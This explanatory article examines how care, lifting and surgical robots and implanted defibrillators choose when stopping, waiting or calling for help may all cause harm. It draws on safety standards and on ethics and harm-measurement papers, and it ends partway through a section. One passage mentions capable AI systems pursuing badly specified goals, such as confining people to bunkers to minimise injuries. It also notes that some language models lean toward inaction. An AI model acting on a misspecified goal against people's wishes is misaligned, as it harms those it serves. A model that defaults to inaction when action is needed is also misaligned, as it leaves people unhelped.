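# How humanoid and healthcare robots can choose when no action is safe

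## What it means for a robot to have no safe default action

A robot has no safe default action when stopping, waiting and calling for help could each injure someone or override a person's wishes. This problem arises in machines that work on or close to human bodies, such as humanoid robots, patient lifts, surgical robots and some implants. Most other machines, such as lathes and warehouse carts, have a safe default because they are usually no longer dangerous once they stop moving.

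Three cases show how a robot can end up with no safe default action. In the first, a robot is lifting an old man from his bed into a wheelchair, and he is in the air when a motor in one of its arms begins to fail. In the second, a care robot brings a woman her tablets at the time her doctor set, and she refuses them. The third involves an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), a device in the chest that automatically detects dangerous heart rhythms and treats them, with an electric shock if needed. The ICD detects a lethal rhythm in a patient who is already dying of cancer.

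The ICD is not a robot in the engineer's sense. The international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), defines a robot as a mechanism that is programmable in two or more axes, moves within its environment, and has a degree of autonomy. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". An ICD has no moving limbs, but it fits that definition of autonomy better than most robots do, and it usually treats the patient before a nurse could arrive.

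### Default actions and safe states

A default action is what a system does when it is uncertain, faulty or without instructions, usually stopping, waiting or calling a person. A default is safe only if it leads to a safe state, which is a condition the machine can enter and stay in without unacceptable risk to anyone. The machine must be able to reach that state from wherever it is, and the state must remain safe until someone comes.

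The safe state for ordinary machinery is to have no power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how a protective stop cuts the power and the machine coasts or brakes to a harmless standstill. This requires no judgement, because the stop works whatever the fault was and whoever is standing nearby. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, so its safe state is a standstill that motors and software must keep in balance. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls the stable posture in which an emergency stop should end the *minimum risk condition*, an apt term because some risk remains.

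Stopping would not keep the man in mid-air safe. If the arms lose power, he may fall. If the joints lock, he hangs there with his weight on a few points of his frail body, still held up by a failing motor. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) lists injury and death among the possible results when a surgical robot powers down during an operation. Stopping is also morally different once the robot has begun work. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) points out that a surgical robot that leaves a sponge in the incision has arguably caused the infection that follows, even though it only failed to finish the job.

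Waiting is a good choice for a machine that lacks information, provided nothing gets worse in the meantime. The woman with the tablets may change her mind in ten minutes, and if the tablets are vitamins, the robot could ask again tomorrow. If they prevent seizures, the danger grows as the last dose wears off. For the ICD, waiting is much the same as withholding treatment. In ventricular fibrillation, for example, the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood, and the patient dies within minutes.

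Calling a person is never a complete default, because the robot still needs a default for the time before help arrives. Hutler and colleagues count calling a person among the abilities a robot needs if it is to do no harm. They argue that where the robot is responsible for a possible harm, it must either avoid that harm or hand the decision to a human partner. But no cardiologist can reach the ICD's patient in time. The lifting robot can summon a nurse, but until she comes it must still hold the man, lower him or carry on. In the medicine case, waiting is often harmless and a call is quite feasible, but the call discloses a refusal that the woman may have wanted to keep private.

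### Physical, clinical and moral reasons

A robot can lack a safe default for a physical reason, when neither it nor the person it supports has a stable resting position within reach. This happens partway through the transfer from bed to chair. The robot could have stopped without harm a minute earlier, while the man was still lying on his bed, or a minute later, once he was in the chair. Better hardware and planning can shorten or remove this dangerous interval, for instance with brakes that hold a load when the power fails, or a path that keeps the mattress underneath him for as long as possible.

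The reason may instead be clinical, when treatment and delay both cause harm. Hutler and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding whether to attempt a risky operation to save a limb. The patient clearly benefits if it succeeds, but a failed operation may itself cause harm. The dying patient's ICD must make a similar choice very quickly. A shock may hurt and may give the patient a few more weeks of illness, but without it the patient dies now. A brake or sling would not help here. Better information might, such as a reliable prognosis or a record of what the patient wanted, but the device would need it before the arrhythmia starts.

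Even when a robot's hardware works and its predictions are right, every option can still breach a duty to someone. Suppose the woman understands exactly what her tablets do and still refuses them. If the robot keeps pressing her or hides the drug in her food, it overrides her decision. If it accepts her refusal, it lets her fall ill, which its visit was meant to prevent. If it tells her daughter, it breaks a confidence.

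Real cases mix these reasons. The ICD's choice is clinical, and also becomes moral if the patient once asked for no further shocks. A refused tablet raises a clinical question only when the missed dose matters. Identifying which reason applies is still useful, because a team will spend money in the wrong place if it treats a moral conflict as a hardware fault, and may never fit a missing brake if it thinks the problem is a dilemma.

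The lack of a safe default does not by itself make a choice hard. If the arm motor starts to fail when the man is a hand's breadth above the wheelchair, stopping and waiting are both bad options, but lowering him into the seat is plainly the best thing to do. This is ordinary risk, where every option carries some chance of harm but one is better than the others, and the robot only has to find it. Many deliberate injuries are also ordinary risks in this sense. A surgeon's incision damages the patient, but that is no reason to call off an operation the patient has consented to. Hutler and colleagues conclude that a surgical robot must be able to tell that accepted cut from an accidental nick in an artery.

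The choice becomes hard when the man is halfway across. Locking the joints will certainly press on his ribs. Lowering him to the floor will probably bruise him and might break a hip. Finishing the transfer will probably not hurt him, but there is a small chance he will fall from the height of the robot's arms. None of the three is best on every count, so to rank them the robot needs estimates of how likely each injury is and a way to weigh a certain small injury against an unlikely grave one. It can make the estimates from sensor data, but someone has to decide how to weigh the injuries.

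### Machine ethics and the four principles

Machine ethics is the study of how to make a machine's own choices follow ethical considerations. Hutler and colleagues describe this as ethics *for* robots, and distinguish it from the ethics *of* robots. The ethics *of* robots concerns the choices of the people who develop and use them, such as whether to build a lifting robot or whether a care home may use one in place of staff on the night shift. Ethics *for* robots concerns the rules that guide a robot's choices when no human is supervising it, such as whether to lower the man or hold him. Saying that a robot makes choices does not imply that it has a mind. Hutler and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean the ability to carry out tasks in new situations without complete outside control, and they leave open whether a robot has intentions.

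The Partnership Principle, as the same paper calls it, connects the two sets of questions. Under this principle, a person may not work with an autonomous robot on a task unless they know or reasonably believe that the robot will not violate the person's own moral, ethical or legal obligations. A nurse who has a duty not to drop a patient still has that duty after assigning the lift to a robot. The principle has exceptions, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps a toe, but the possible harm in healthcare is rarely so slight.

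In *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, Tamir (2025) doubts that developers will be able to code universal ethical rules into care robots in the foreseeable future, and she addresses her proposed framework to the people who program and deploy the robots. For the cases here, the disagreement over whether to put ethical rules in the robot is narrower than it looks. A programmer who decides years in advance that a faulty arm should lock its joints has already decided what the robot should do with the man it is holding in the air, without seeing him.

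Most of this literature borrows its vocabulary from medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Respect for autonomy requires carers to honour a capable person's own decisions. Beneficence is the duty to do good, including preventing harm from other causes, and nonmaleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Justice requires a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, which matters when one robot has to attend to two residents. Respect for autonomy conflicts with beneficence in the case of the refused tablets, and beneficence conflicts with nonmaleficence in the case of the surgeon's risky operation.

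Hutler and colleagues treat nonmaleficence as the floor, the minimum that any healthcare robot must meet, and note that practising clinicians often give it a special status over the other three. A floor is useful when at least one option stands on it. In mid-transfer, where locking, lowering and continuing may each injure the man, a flat ban on causing harm may exclude all of them. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics is worse placed still, because it forbids a robot both to harm a human being and to allow harm through inaction. A robot under that law has no way to obey it in any case where acting and not acting both injure. (Whether the difference between doing harm and allowing it should carry moral weight is a dispute of its own.)

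In robotics, as Tamir observes, autonomy means the extent to which a machine operates without human intervention. In medical ethics, autonomy belongs to the patient, and giving a robot more autonomy can easily leave the patient with less.

### Robots in hospitals and care homes in late 2026

Hospital robots now mostly carry things. HCA Florida JFK Hospital has Relay Robotics machines that carry specimens, medications and equipment, and on 30 September NEURA Robotics launched a robot that moves empty beds, as PYMNTS reported in October. In a 2025 pilot at another Florida hospital, robots made 50 deliveries a day and 99.8% succeeded, according to the vendor's own release, Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026). That is about one failure every ten days, and for routine goods a failure will usually mean a late delivery.

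At a hospital in Sherbrooke, Quebec, a delivery robot called THEO ran its routes empty from July to October before staff let it carry real samples. Human porters still transport people, fragile material and urgent samples that call for quick reaction or judgement on the spot, according to Infobae's *Un hospital de Canadá incorpora un robot autónomo* (2026). The robot therefore carries loads for which stopping in the corridor is a tolerable default.

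Robots that deal with patients directly work physically close to them. Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre humanoid on trial in Milan, can stand in for a doctor working remotely, bring a bottle of water or guide a patient to treatment (Digital Journal, *'Alter-Ego'*, 2026). One patient there uses its screen to tell the nurses how much pain he is in (The AZB, *Healthcare Robot*). At a nursing home in Shenzhen, robots lead tai chi, play chess, listen to residents' stories and fold clothes (Global Times, *How large is China's companion robot market?*).

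Robots for closer physical care are still being tested. According to HK01's *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1！倒水手震頻繁 專家：距離實用仍遠*, a humanoid called D1 on trial in a Tokyo care home understood spoken requests and fetched objects, but it repeatedly failed to pour water from a glass jug because its arm trembled and the water spilled. Even so, the Japanese care-home operator Charm Care is buying ¥300 million of shares in a humanoid maker with which it has run experiments since July, according to a company release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). For private homes, robots that are both helpful and lifelike remain "mostly a pipe dream", though some developers are getting closer, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026).

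Of the three cases, only the ICD case fully exists today, as doctors have implanted these devices for decades. The medicine case exists in part. Robots already remind people to take their drugs, and *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a robot doll in a Seoul nursing home that encourages a resident to take hers. Deciding how to respond to a considered refusal is a further step.

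The mid-transfer case is still to come, although RIBA-II, a Japanese research robot, lifted a patient in a demonstration in 2011. In November 2026 a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), described what it called the first unaided transfer from bed to wheelchair by a care robot under laboratory conditions. The robot, AIREC, comes from Waseda University and partners, and it has a wheeled base, so it doesn't have a walking humanoid's trouble with balance. It lifted a 15-kilogram medical manikin with loosely fastened wrists and knees, and its shoulders are too weak for people heavier than about 50 kilograms. It also moved open-loop, playing back a trajectory learned in simulation without using its sensors to correct it. A robot that works like this cannot yet adjust its grip when a living patient slips or struggles, let alone choose between holding him and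 putting him down.

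## Why stopping can injure: humanoids, patient lifts and surgical robots

When someone presses the emergency stop button on a fixed industrial arm, a safety controller reads the signal and two heavy switches called contactors disconnect the motors from their supply. In the design that Ding and colleagues at Siemens use as their reference, either contactor can cut the power if the other jams, and the button and controller together have about six dangerous failures in a billion hours. The arm is bolted to the floor and brakes clamp its joints, so it stays in place without power.

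Engineers sort stops into three categories, according to what happens to the power.

| Stop category | What happens | Fixed industrial arm | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Brakes halt the arm | The legs give way and the robot falls |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then power goes off | The arm slows down, then the brakes hold it | The robot comes to a stand, then falls unless it has first sat or knelt |
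| 2 | The machine stops under control and power stays on | The arm holds its position | The robot stands for as long as its motors, sensors and software keep it balanced |

On arms made by Universal Robots, the red button triggers a Category 1 stop, and a light curtain or scanner typically triggers a Category 2 stop, from which the arm can resume by itself. The right category depends on the hazard. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* recommends Category 0 for a fire, but a gentler stop for a machine handling sheet material, because a sudden loss of power could break the sheet. It also says that a Category 2 stop may not be used as an emergency stop. This is a problem for humanoids, because only a Category 2 stop keeps them standing.

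Ding and colleagues faced this problem when they built a small work cell for a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. If anyone breaks the light curtain, a safety controller sends a wireless command and the robot halts upright. It does not move again until a person acknowledges the stop. The team tentatively compares this to Category 1, but a true Category 1 stop ends with the power off, and they leave open whether and when that would happen here. They can assess every part of the chain up to the controller's output, but they have no failure rate for the robot's response, which depends on balancing software and an onboard computer that is not safety-rated. They therefore claim no certified safety level for the whole system.

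### Whether a walking robot can still stop

A humanoid in mid-stride has one foot on the ground and its weight moving forward, so it may need another step or two before it can stand still. Whether it can stop safely therefore depends on when someone presses the stop button. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* defines V(x) as the probability that the robot's stopping routine, starting from state x, reaches a stable posture within a set time without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint. The robot counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a confidence level the designers choose.

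Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a machine with so many joints, so the team estimated it by simulation. They started the stopping routine at many different moments in a task, recorded whether each stop succeeded, and trained a neural network to predict the result. Most moments in an ordinary walk are easy to stop from, so later rounds of simulation focused on moments when the outcome was less certain. The monitor automatically triggers a stop when its estimate drops below α, ideally while a safe stop is still likely. The team also ran it on a real G1.

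This helps when a robot is walking empty-handed on a known task. It is less useful in the mid-transfer case, because the study's stable posture is standing with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. A robot holding a man could not adopt that posture without letting go of him. A care robot would need a different stopping posture for each stage of a lift. It would also need simulations that include a soft, moving and possibly frightened person.

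*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) points out that forcing an upright stop during a fast run or a sharp turn can be worse than a controlled fall. Its system learns a stopping routine and two estimates of whether stopping is still possible, then uses the estimates to choose between a stop and a fall. In simulation, it stopped a G1 successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states and failed from about 6,500, all taken from recorded human movements outside its training data. These states are a poor guide to how often a robot would fall while walking slowly round a ward, but the result shows that even a purpose-built stopping routine fails from some states.

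When the system predicted that a stop was possible, it was right 99.78% of the time, but it also wrongly cleared 3.89% of the states from which stopping failed. Near a frail person, this is the most serious kind of error, because the robot uses the last moments before it falls to try to stay upright instead of choosing how to fall.

### How hard a humanoid falls

A rough calculation shows how serious a fall can be. The figures are an illustration and do not describe any particular product, though the mass of 68 kilograms matches the 150-pound robot in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. Suppose that the robot is 1.7 metres tall and that its weight is spread evenly, so its centre of mass is 0.85 metres above the floor. The energy released in a fall is mass × gravity × height:

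68 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.85 m ≈ 570 joules

The falling robot has about the same energy as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from nearly six metres. If it topples like a stiff pole pivoting at its feet, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour). This is faster than if the head had dropped on its own from the same height, because the rest of the body helps to speed it up.

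A person in the way would not absorb all 570 joules, because the floor and the robot's own joints would take some of the energy. A glancing blow from an arm is also much less dangerous than the torso landing on someone's chest. But an old person with brittle bones can break a hip just by falling over, so even a fraction of this energy is dangerous. *Beyond the Collision* warns that the robot's fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that made someone stop the robot.

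### Alternatives to cutting the power

The robot can instead make a controlled descent, bending its legs as it goes down. Energy is proportional to height, so if the robot in the example lowers its centre of mass to 0.4 metres before it loses balance, the remaining fall releases about 270 joules instead of 570. It can also turn to fall away from people. Both manoeuvres need working legs, time and free floor. A robot standing between a bed and a wheelchair has little free floor, and it is usually leaning towards the person it is helping.

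Kneeling or sitting leaves the robot in a posture it can keep without power. A Category 1 stop then makes sense again, because the robot can sit down before its motors switch off. This is probably the best default for a humanoid standing idle in a care home. But it takes longer than a simple halt, and a heavy robot folding its legs can trap a foot or a walking frame. A resident who was leaning on the robot also loses their support as it goes down.

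Stepping away before stopping protects a bystander but removes support from anyone relying on the robot. If it is steadying a woman on her way to the toilet, moving a metre back may make her fall. Even when nobody is holding on, the robot must check that the floor behind it is clear, and suddenly backing away may startle an unsteady person.

The most reliable protection in a factory is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall. A circle with a radius of 1.7 metres covers about 9 square metres, twice the floor area of the Siemens cell, and the robot may stumble some distance before it falls. Few bedrooms have that much free space. More importantly, a care robot has to touch people to do its job. Mobile warehouse robots are safe mainly because they avoid contact and stop when someone comes close, as Melonie Wise explains in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, but a humanoid is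 of little use unless it can touch things.

A backup battery would keep the balancing motors running when the main supply fails. This helps with a flat battery or a broken cable, but not with a seized motor, a faulty sensor or an error in the balancing software. The extra battery also makes the robot heavier, which increases the energy of any fall. Designers can also duplicate sensors and computers, but a second computer running the same faulty software will probably produce the same error.

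These measures work best together and on a robot with empty hands. A robot on a wide enough wheeled base stays upright without power, which removes much of the problem, but it may still be holding someone when it stops.

### The mid-transfer case: hold, lower, continue or release

In this case, the robot is holding the old man in the air, halfway between the bed and the wheelchair, when a motor in one arm begins to fail. An ordinary electric patient hoist can also get stuck halfway, but it holds the patient in a sling, usually has a manual way to lower them, and has a carer standing beside it. The robot has its arms under the man's back and knees, and may be alone with him.

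**Holding** him still gives a nurse time to arrive. If the arms have brakes that lock without power, the failing motor doesn't have to carry his weight, and holding him may be the gentlest option for the first few seconds. The danger grows with time, because the pressure of the arms can bruise thin skin or make it hard to breathe, and he may struggle. A humanoid must also keep its balance, so its legs and software have to work for as long as the hold lasts.

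**Lowering** him to the floor leaves him where he can safely wait. On the way down, the robot has to bend deeply with a heavy load in front of it, which strains its knees and the arm that is already failing. He may land on a hip or an elbow, or slide out of the robot's arms as their angle changes. He will then be on a hard floor, perhaps cold and in pain, and staff will have to lift him again. Early in the transfer, the robot can avoid most of this by putting him back on the bed.

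**Continuing** to the wheelchair keeps the man in the air for the least time if the chair is close. The remaining motors may be able to share the load, and he might then notice nothing. But if the arm gives out on the way, he falls from full height and may strike the armrest or the footplate. The robot would need to measure the arm's remaining strength and adjust the rest of the lift to it, which AIREC could not do.

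**Releasing** him is nearly always the worst of the four. Suppose he weighs 60 kilograms and his centre of mass is 0.9 metres up. He would hit the floor after 0.4 seconds, too soon for him to put out a hand, at about 4 metres per second and with roughly 530 joules of energy. Letting go is reasonable only when he is almost in the seat, or when the robot is about to fall and would otherwise land on him.

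Releasing him can also knock the robot over. If the man's weight is 40 centimetres in front of a 68-kilogram humanoid, it shifts their combined centre of mass forward by about 19 centimetres, probably past the robot's toes. The robot has to lean back to compensate, so when his weight is suddenly gone, it is leaning too far back and must step quickly or fall. The same happens if he slips out of its arms, so an arm fault can make the robot lose its balance within a second.

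The best option changes during the transfer, so a fixed rule such as "lock the joints on any fault" is right for only part of the movement. Storing a different fallback for each part would be a modest improvement and would require no ethical reasoning by the robot. In the middle of the transfer, though, the robot would still have to compare predicted injuries. Testing each motor under load before the lift begins would also help, because refusing to start at that point would do the man very little harm.

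### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots stand on a heavy base and do not need to balance, so locking their arms is mechanically safe. But the patient's chest still rises, the heart still beats and a cut vessel keeps bleeding. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch warn that a power-down during surgery can injure or kill, and this is true even if the robot stops perfectly.

The effect of halting a surgical robot depends on what its instruments are doing. If a clamp is closed on a bleeding artery, freezing in place helps because the clamp keeps the artery shut. If the robot halts a second earlier, with the jaws still open, the artery keeps bleeding while the staff clear the robot out of the way. If an instrument halts while gripping delicate tissue, its closed jaws may crush the tissue, and the rigid instrument may tear it if the patient coughs. Opening the jaws automatically is not a safe general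 rule either, since they may be holding a bleeding vessel shut. Withdrawing the instrument along the path it entered is a sensible default when it is holding nothing, but not when it is halfway through a stitch.

When a surgical robot stops mid-operation, who has to recover depends on how much of the work the robot was doing. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of robot autonomy in Science Robotics in 2017. At level 0, the surgeon controls every movement. At level 1, the robot assists, for example by keeping an instrument away from a forbidden area. At level 2, it carries out a set task, such as a row of stitches, and at level 3, it proposes plans from which the surgeon chooses. A level 4 robot makes surgical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and a level 5 robot needs no surgeon.

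At the two lowest levels, the surgeon is operating when the robot fails and knows what each instrument is holding. They can switch to hand-held instruments or to open surgery. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon may have been watching and must first work out what the robot had finished. By level 4, they may be supervising an operation they have not planned in detail, and the time they need to take over adds to the risk. At level 5, the robot must manage the recovery itself, so stopping is no longer a complete response to a fault.

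The best-known recent experiment in autonomous surgery relies on correcting errors during the procedure. *SRT-H*, published in July 2025 by Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues, describes a robot that performed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on organs taken from dead pigs. One model monitors the operation and gives instructions in ordinary language, including corrections when something has gone wrong, and a second model turns these instructions into movements. The robot completed the procedure without human help on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had seen in training. It made errors along the way but recovered from them, an ability the team credits largely to the two-model design.

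Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Recovery was also easier than it would be in a living patient, because a dead organ does not bleed or move with breathing. The robot could miss, pause and try again with almost no consequence. The experiment is good evidence that a robot can notice a misplaced instrument and reposition it, but it does not show what the robot would do if it nicked an artery and had only seconds to act.

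### Safety standards for humanoids and care robots

Some robots fall over when they lose power. Prather, who works for the standards body ASTM International, notes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no current standard fully addresses the risks of dynamic balance. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) devotes more than a quarter of its length to stability.

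The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. ISO's proposal, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, explains that the standards for industrial arms do not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the one for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not apply in factories. The new standard will cover any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 says the industry struggled to agree on what a humanoid is, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The committee therefore defined the category by what happens when the power goes off.

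Work on ISO 25785-1 officially began in May 2025. It involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, who aim to publish the standard around May 2028. In June 2026 the committee was reviewing a first full draft (stage 30.20). That draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes household, medical, surgical and rehabilitation robots, and refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for non-industrial settings. The standard would therefore not cover a humanoid in a nursing home, even after publication.

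ISO 13482 is closer to the cases here. The current edition (ISO, 2014) covers physical contact between people and personal care robots but excludes medical devices. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, identified gaps in it and called for a new standard for robots in public places. According to ISO, the final draft of the replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was registered for approval (stage 50.00) on 24 July 2025. It was still at that stage in June 2026.

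The draft of this revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has sections on power failure, stopping, stability and autonomous decisions. It also warns designers to check whether standard figures for how fast people approach a machine suit elderly people and children. But it removes the old clauses on robots that carry people, sets no requirements for transporting people, and still excludes medical devices. The robot lifting the old man might count as a medical device, in which case medical rules would apply. Otherwise, its designer has only the draft's general requirements, which don't specify what the robot should do with a person in mid-air.

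Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, criticises the revision more broadly in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that a person and a robot continually change each other's behaviour, so safety does not depend on the machine alone. The revision acknowledges hazards such as wrong autonomous decisions, but in his view it lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for the hazards this interaction creates. The 2024 draft does have a subsection on verifying autonomous decisions, so Lee's criticism is fairer as a complaint that the standard requires too little.

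The mid-transfer case supports Lee's main point. A robot may pass every test with a manikin and still drop a man who grabs its arm in fright, because his movement changes the load the robot is trying to balance. Lee also asks whose way of walking should count as normal, and notes that older adults, often the main intended users, are not systematically represented in the groups writing the standard. A committee that tests a robot's stopping routine with healthy adults in effect decides how much risk a frail person should bear.

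## Whether doing nothing should count as the default

When every option carries a risk, a designer may still want the robot to do nothing unless it has a strong reason to act. Many people judge each other this way, and blame someone who pushes a stranger into a river more than someone who fails to throw him a rope. This default is harder to justify for a machine installed to intervene, such as an implantable defibrillator (ICD) or a lifting robot.

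### The case for holding back

Philosophers distinguish between doing harm, which means causing it, and allowing harm, which means failing to prevent it. Many hold that the moral reasons against doing a harm are stronger than those against allowing the same harm. D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* illustrates this with two choices. It seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others, but acceptable to leave one person to drown in order to save three. In both cases one person dies and three are saved, so the difference must lie in how the one person comes to die.

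Hutler and colleagues build this distinction into nonmaleficence. As they read it, the principle forbids directly harming one person even to protect many others. Clinicians should also prefer the treatment least likely to cause harm, even when a riskier one could do more good. By nonmaleficence alone, a surgeon considering a risky operation to save a limb should not operate, and the patient might lose the limb. In practice, the surgeon also weighs the benefit and the patient's wishes, so nonmaleficence cannot settle the decision by itself.

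Another argument for holding back is that machines have poor judgement. In 2023, Hutler and colleagues doubted that robots had a better sense of what matters morally than a domestic dog. Nobody would ask a search-and-rescue dog to choose between the victim more likely to survive the night and the one with more years ahead. Hutler and colleagues were also wary of letting a robot decide whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which a nurse sometimes has to do. AI models have changed a great deal since then, although some language models are biased towards inaction. In any case, a robot with poor judgement will also be wrong about when to hold back, so its poor judgement is a reason for inaction only where a mistaken action usually does more damage than a mistaken failure to act.

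Some people who work on AI safety would give inaction a special status in the software, as a "no operation" output that the system selects whenever all its other options look unacceptable. They worry about very capable AI systems that pursue a badly specified goal. An AI told to minimise injuries, for example, might confine everyone to padded bunkers. Issuing no commands will not cause an irreversible global catastrophe. Programmers would have to build in this special status because it would not arise naturally.

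Supporters of this idea accept that freezing can be dangerous when a machine is already controlling something, such as a moving train or a failing electric grid. They suggest leaving those jobs to people or simpler machines for now. This is reasonable advice about a general-purpose AI, but it doesn't help a robot that is already holding a patient.

"No operation" also has no clear meaning for a robot. If the software sends no new command, the arms may keep following the last one. If it sends no current to the motors and the arms have no brakes, the man falls. Holding him still in the air looks most like doing nothing, but it may require many small corrections every second.

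A flat ban on risky actions has a similar problem. D'Alessandro points out that almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that may take no such chance cannot act at all. Designers could instead permit any action that is, say, at least 99% likely to be safe. The robot could then start an ordinary lift, but if holding, lowering and continuing all fell below 99% in mid-transfer, the rule would forbid all three and the robot would still need a way to rank them.

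### When doing nothing breaches a duty

Asimov's First Law does not favour inaction, because one clause forbids a robot from allowing harm "through inaction" (quoted in Evans, 2023, *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them*). Hutler and colleagues object that this clause blurs nonmaleficence with beneficence. The clause also has no obvious limit. Someone in a care home is nearly always at risk of falling, so a robot that took it literally could never leave to recharge.

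The clause is meant to stop robots from standing idly by, but it would also stop a capable adult, such as the woman who won't take her tablets, from refusing treatment. Asimov's Second Law requires robots to obey people, which Evans reads as a requirement to act with their consent, but only where obedience does not conflict with the First Law. If the tablets prevent seizures and she tells the robot to leave her alone, its duty not to allow harm overrides her order.

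Hutler and colleagues propose a narrower duty. They argue that designers must first define a robot's *sphere of responsibility*, meaning the harms it is responsible for avoiding or preventing, given its task, abilities and surroundings. An eldercare robot that cannot climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can hear that someone has fallen. It may have to stop a small child from swallowing a button, but it may have no duty to stop a competent adult who chooses to do something risky. Responsibility here means only that the robot must take a harm into account, not that anyone can blame the robot for it.

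The sphere includes some failures to act, because a robot that has taken on a task can cause harm by leaving it unfinished, as in the example of the forgotten surgical sponge. The same applies to the lift. A robot that declines to lift the man from his bed leaves him no worse off. But once he is in the air, he depends on the robot completely, and if it freezes until its arm gives way, it has caused his fall.

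Hutler and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is hard to draw in advance. If it depends on the robot's abilities, a manufacturer could reduce its robot's responsibilities by leaving out a fall detector. The robot's assigned task is a better starting point, because a care home that relies on a robot to watch residents at night can reasonably demand the sensors that the task requires.

Medical ethicists have long debated a similar question, whether withdrawing a treatment differs morally from withholding it. Many doctors find it harder to switch off a ventilator than not to start it, because switching it off requires an act, the patient already depends on the machine, and the family may feel that the staff have abandoned him. Beauchamp and Childress, like many professional guidelines, reject the distinction. If a treatment no longer helps the patient, or the patient refuses it, the reasons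 that would have justified not starting it also justify stopping it. They add that the distinction can harm patients, because a doctor who believes that a treatment cannot be stopped may continue it too long or never try it on someone it could have helped.

Letting go of the man halfway through the lift is much worse than never picking him up. This doesn't necessarily prove them wrong, because the danger has a different source in each case. The ventilator patient was already dying of his illness and the machine delayed his death, whereas the old man was safe in his bed until the robot lifted him. Withdrawing support is close to never having offered it when the machine was only postponing an existing danger, as an ICD does (which matters when doctors consider switching one off near death), but it is much closer to injuring the person when the machine created the danger.

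The debate also undermines the common habit in software of treating whatever is already running as neutral. A robot that keeps a drip going after the patient has asked it to stop is treating him against his wishes, even though it has changed nothing.

### Measuring harm against an alternative

In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Richens, Beard and Thompson turn these intuitions into a quantity that a machine can calculate. They start from a widely accepted philosophical account, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague, so they compare the action with a specific alternative. They call this alternative the default action, but *reference action* is clearer, because it is used only for comparison and need not be what the machine does when it is uncertain.

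For an action a, taken in circumstances x and followed by outcome y, the counterfactual harm compared with a reference action r is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(r) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(r, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Y(r) is the outcome the reference action r would have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. For each possible outcome y′, the first term is the probability that r would have led to it, given what actually happened. The second term is how much better off the person would then have been, or zero if they would have been no better off. The sum becomes an integral when outcomes vary continuously. To estimate the harm before acting, the machine averages h over the outcomes the action might have.

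Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are identical:

- Treatment 1: 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8
- Treatment 2: 0.8

If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies but would have lived under the reference action. If the reference action is to give no treatment, treatment 1 has zero expected harm, because everyone who dies after receiving it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100. If the allergy is unrelated to the disease, half of those 20 would have recovered without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1, which is consistent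 with this result.

The figure of 0.1 can't be calculated from the survival rates alone. They are compatible with any number from 0 to 20 such deaths per 100 patients, depending on how many of the allergic patients would have recovered untreated. Nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient to find out. The calculation therefore needs a causal model of why each patient lives or dies, and an error in that model can make a harmful treatment look harmless.

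### How the reference action changes the answer

The result also depends on the reference action. The first row of the table uses no treatment as the reference, and the other rows use the same model with the other two references.

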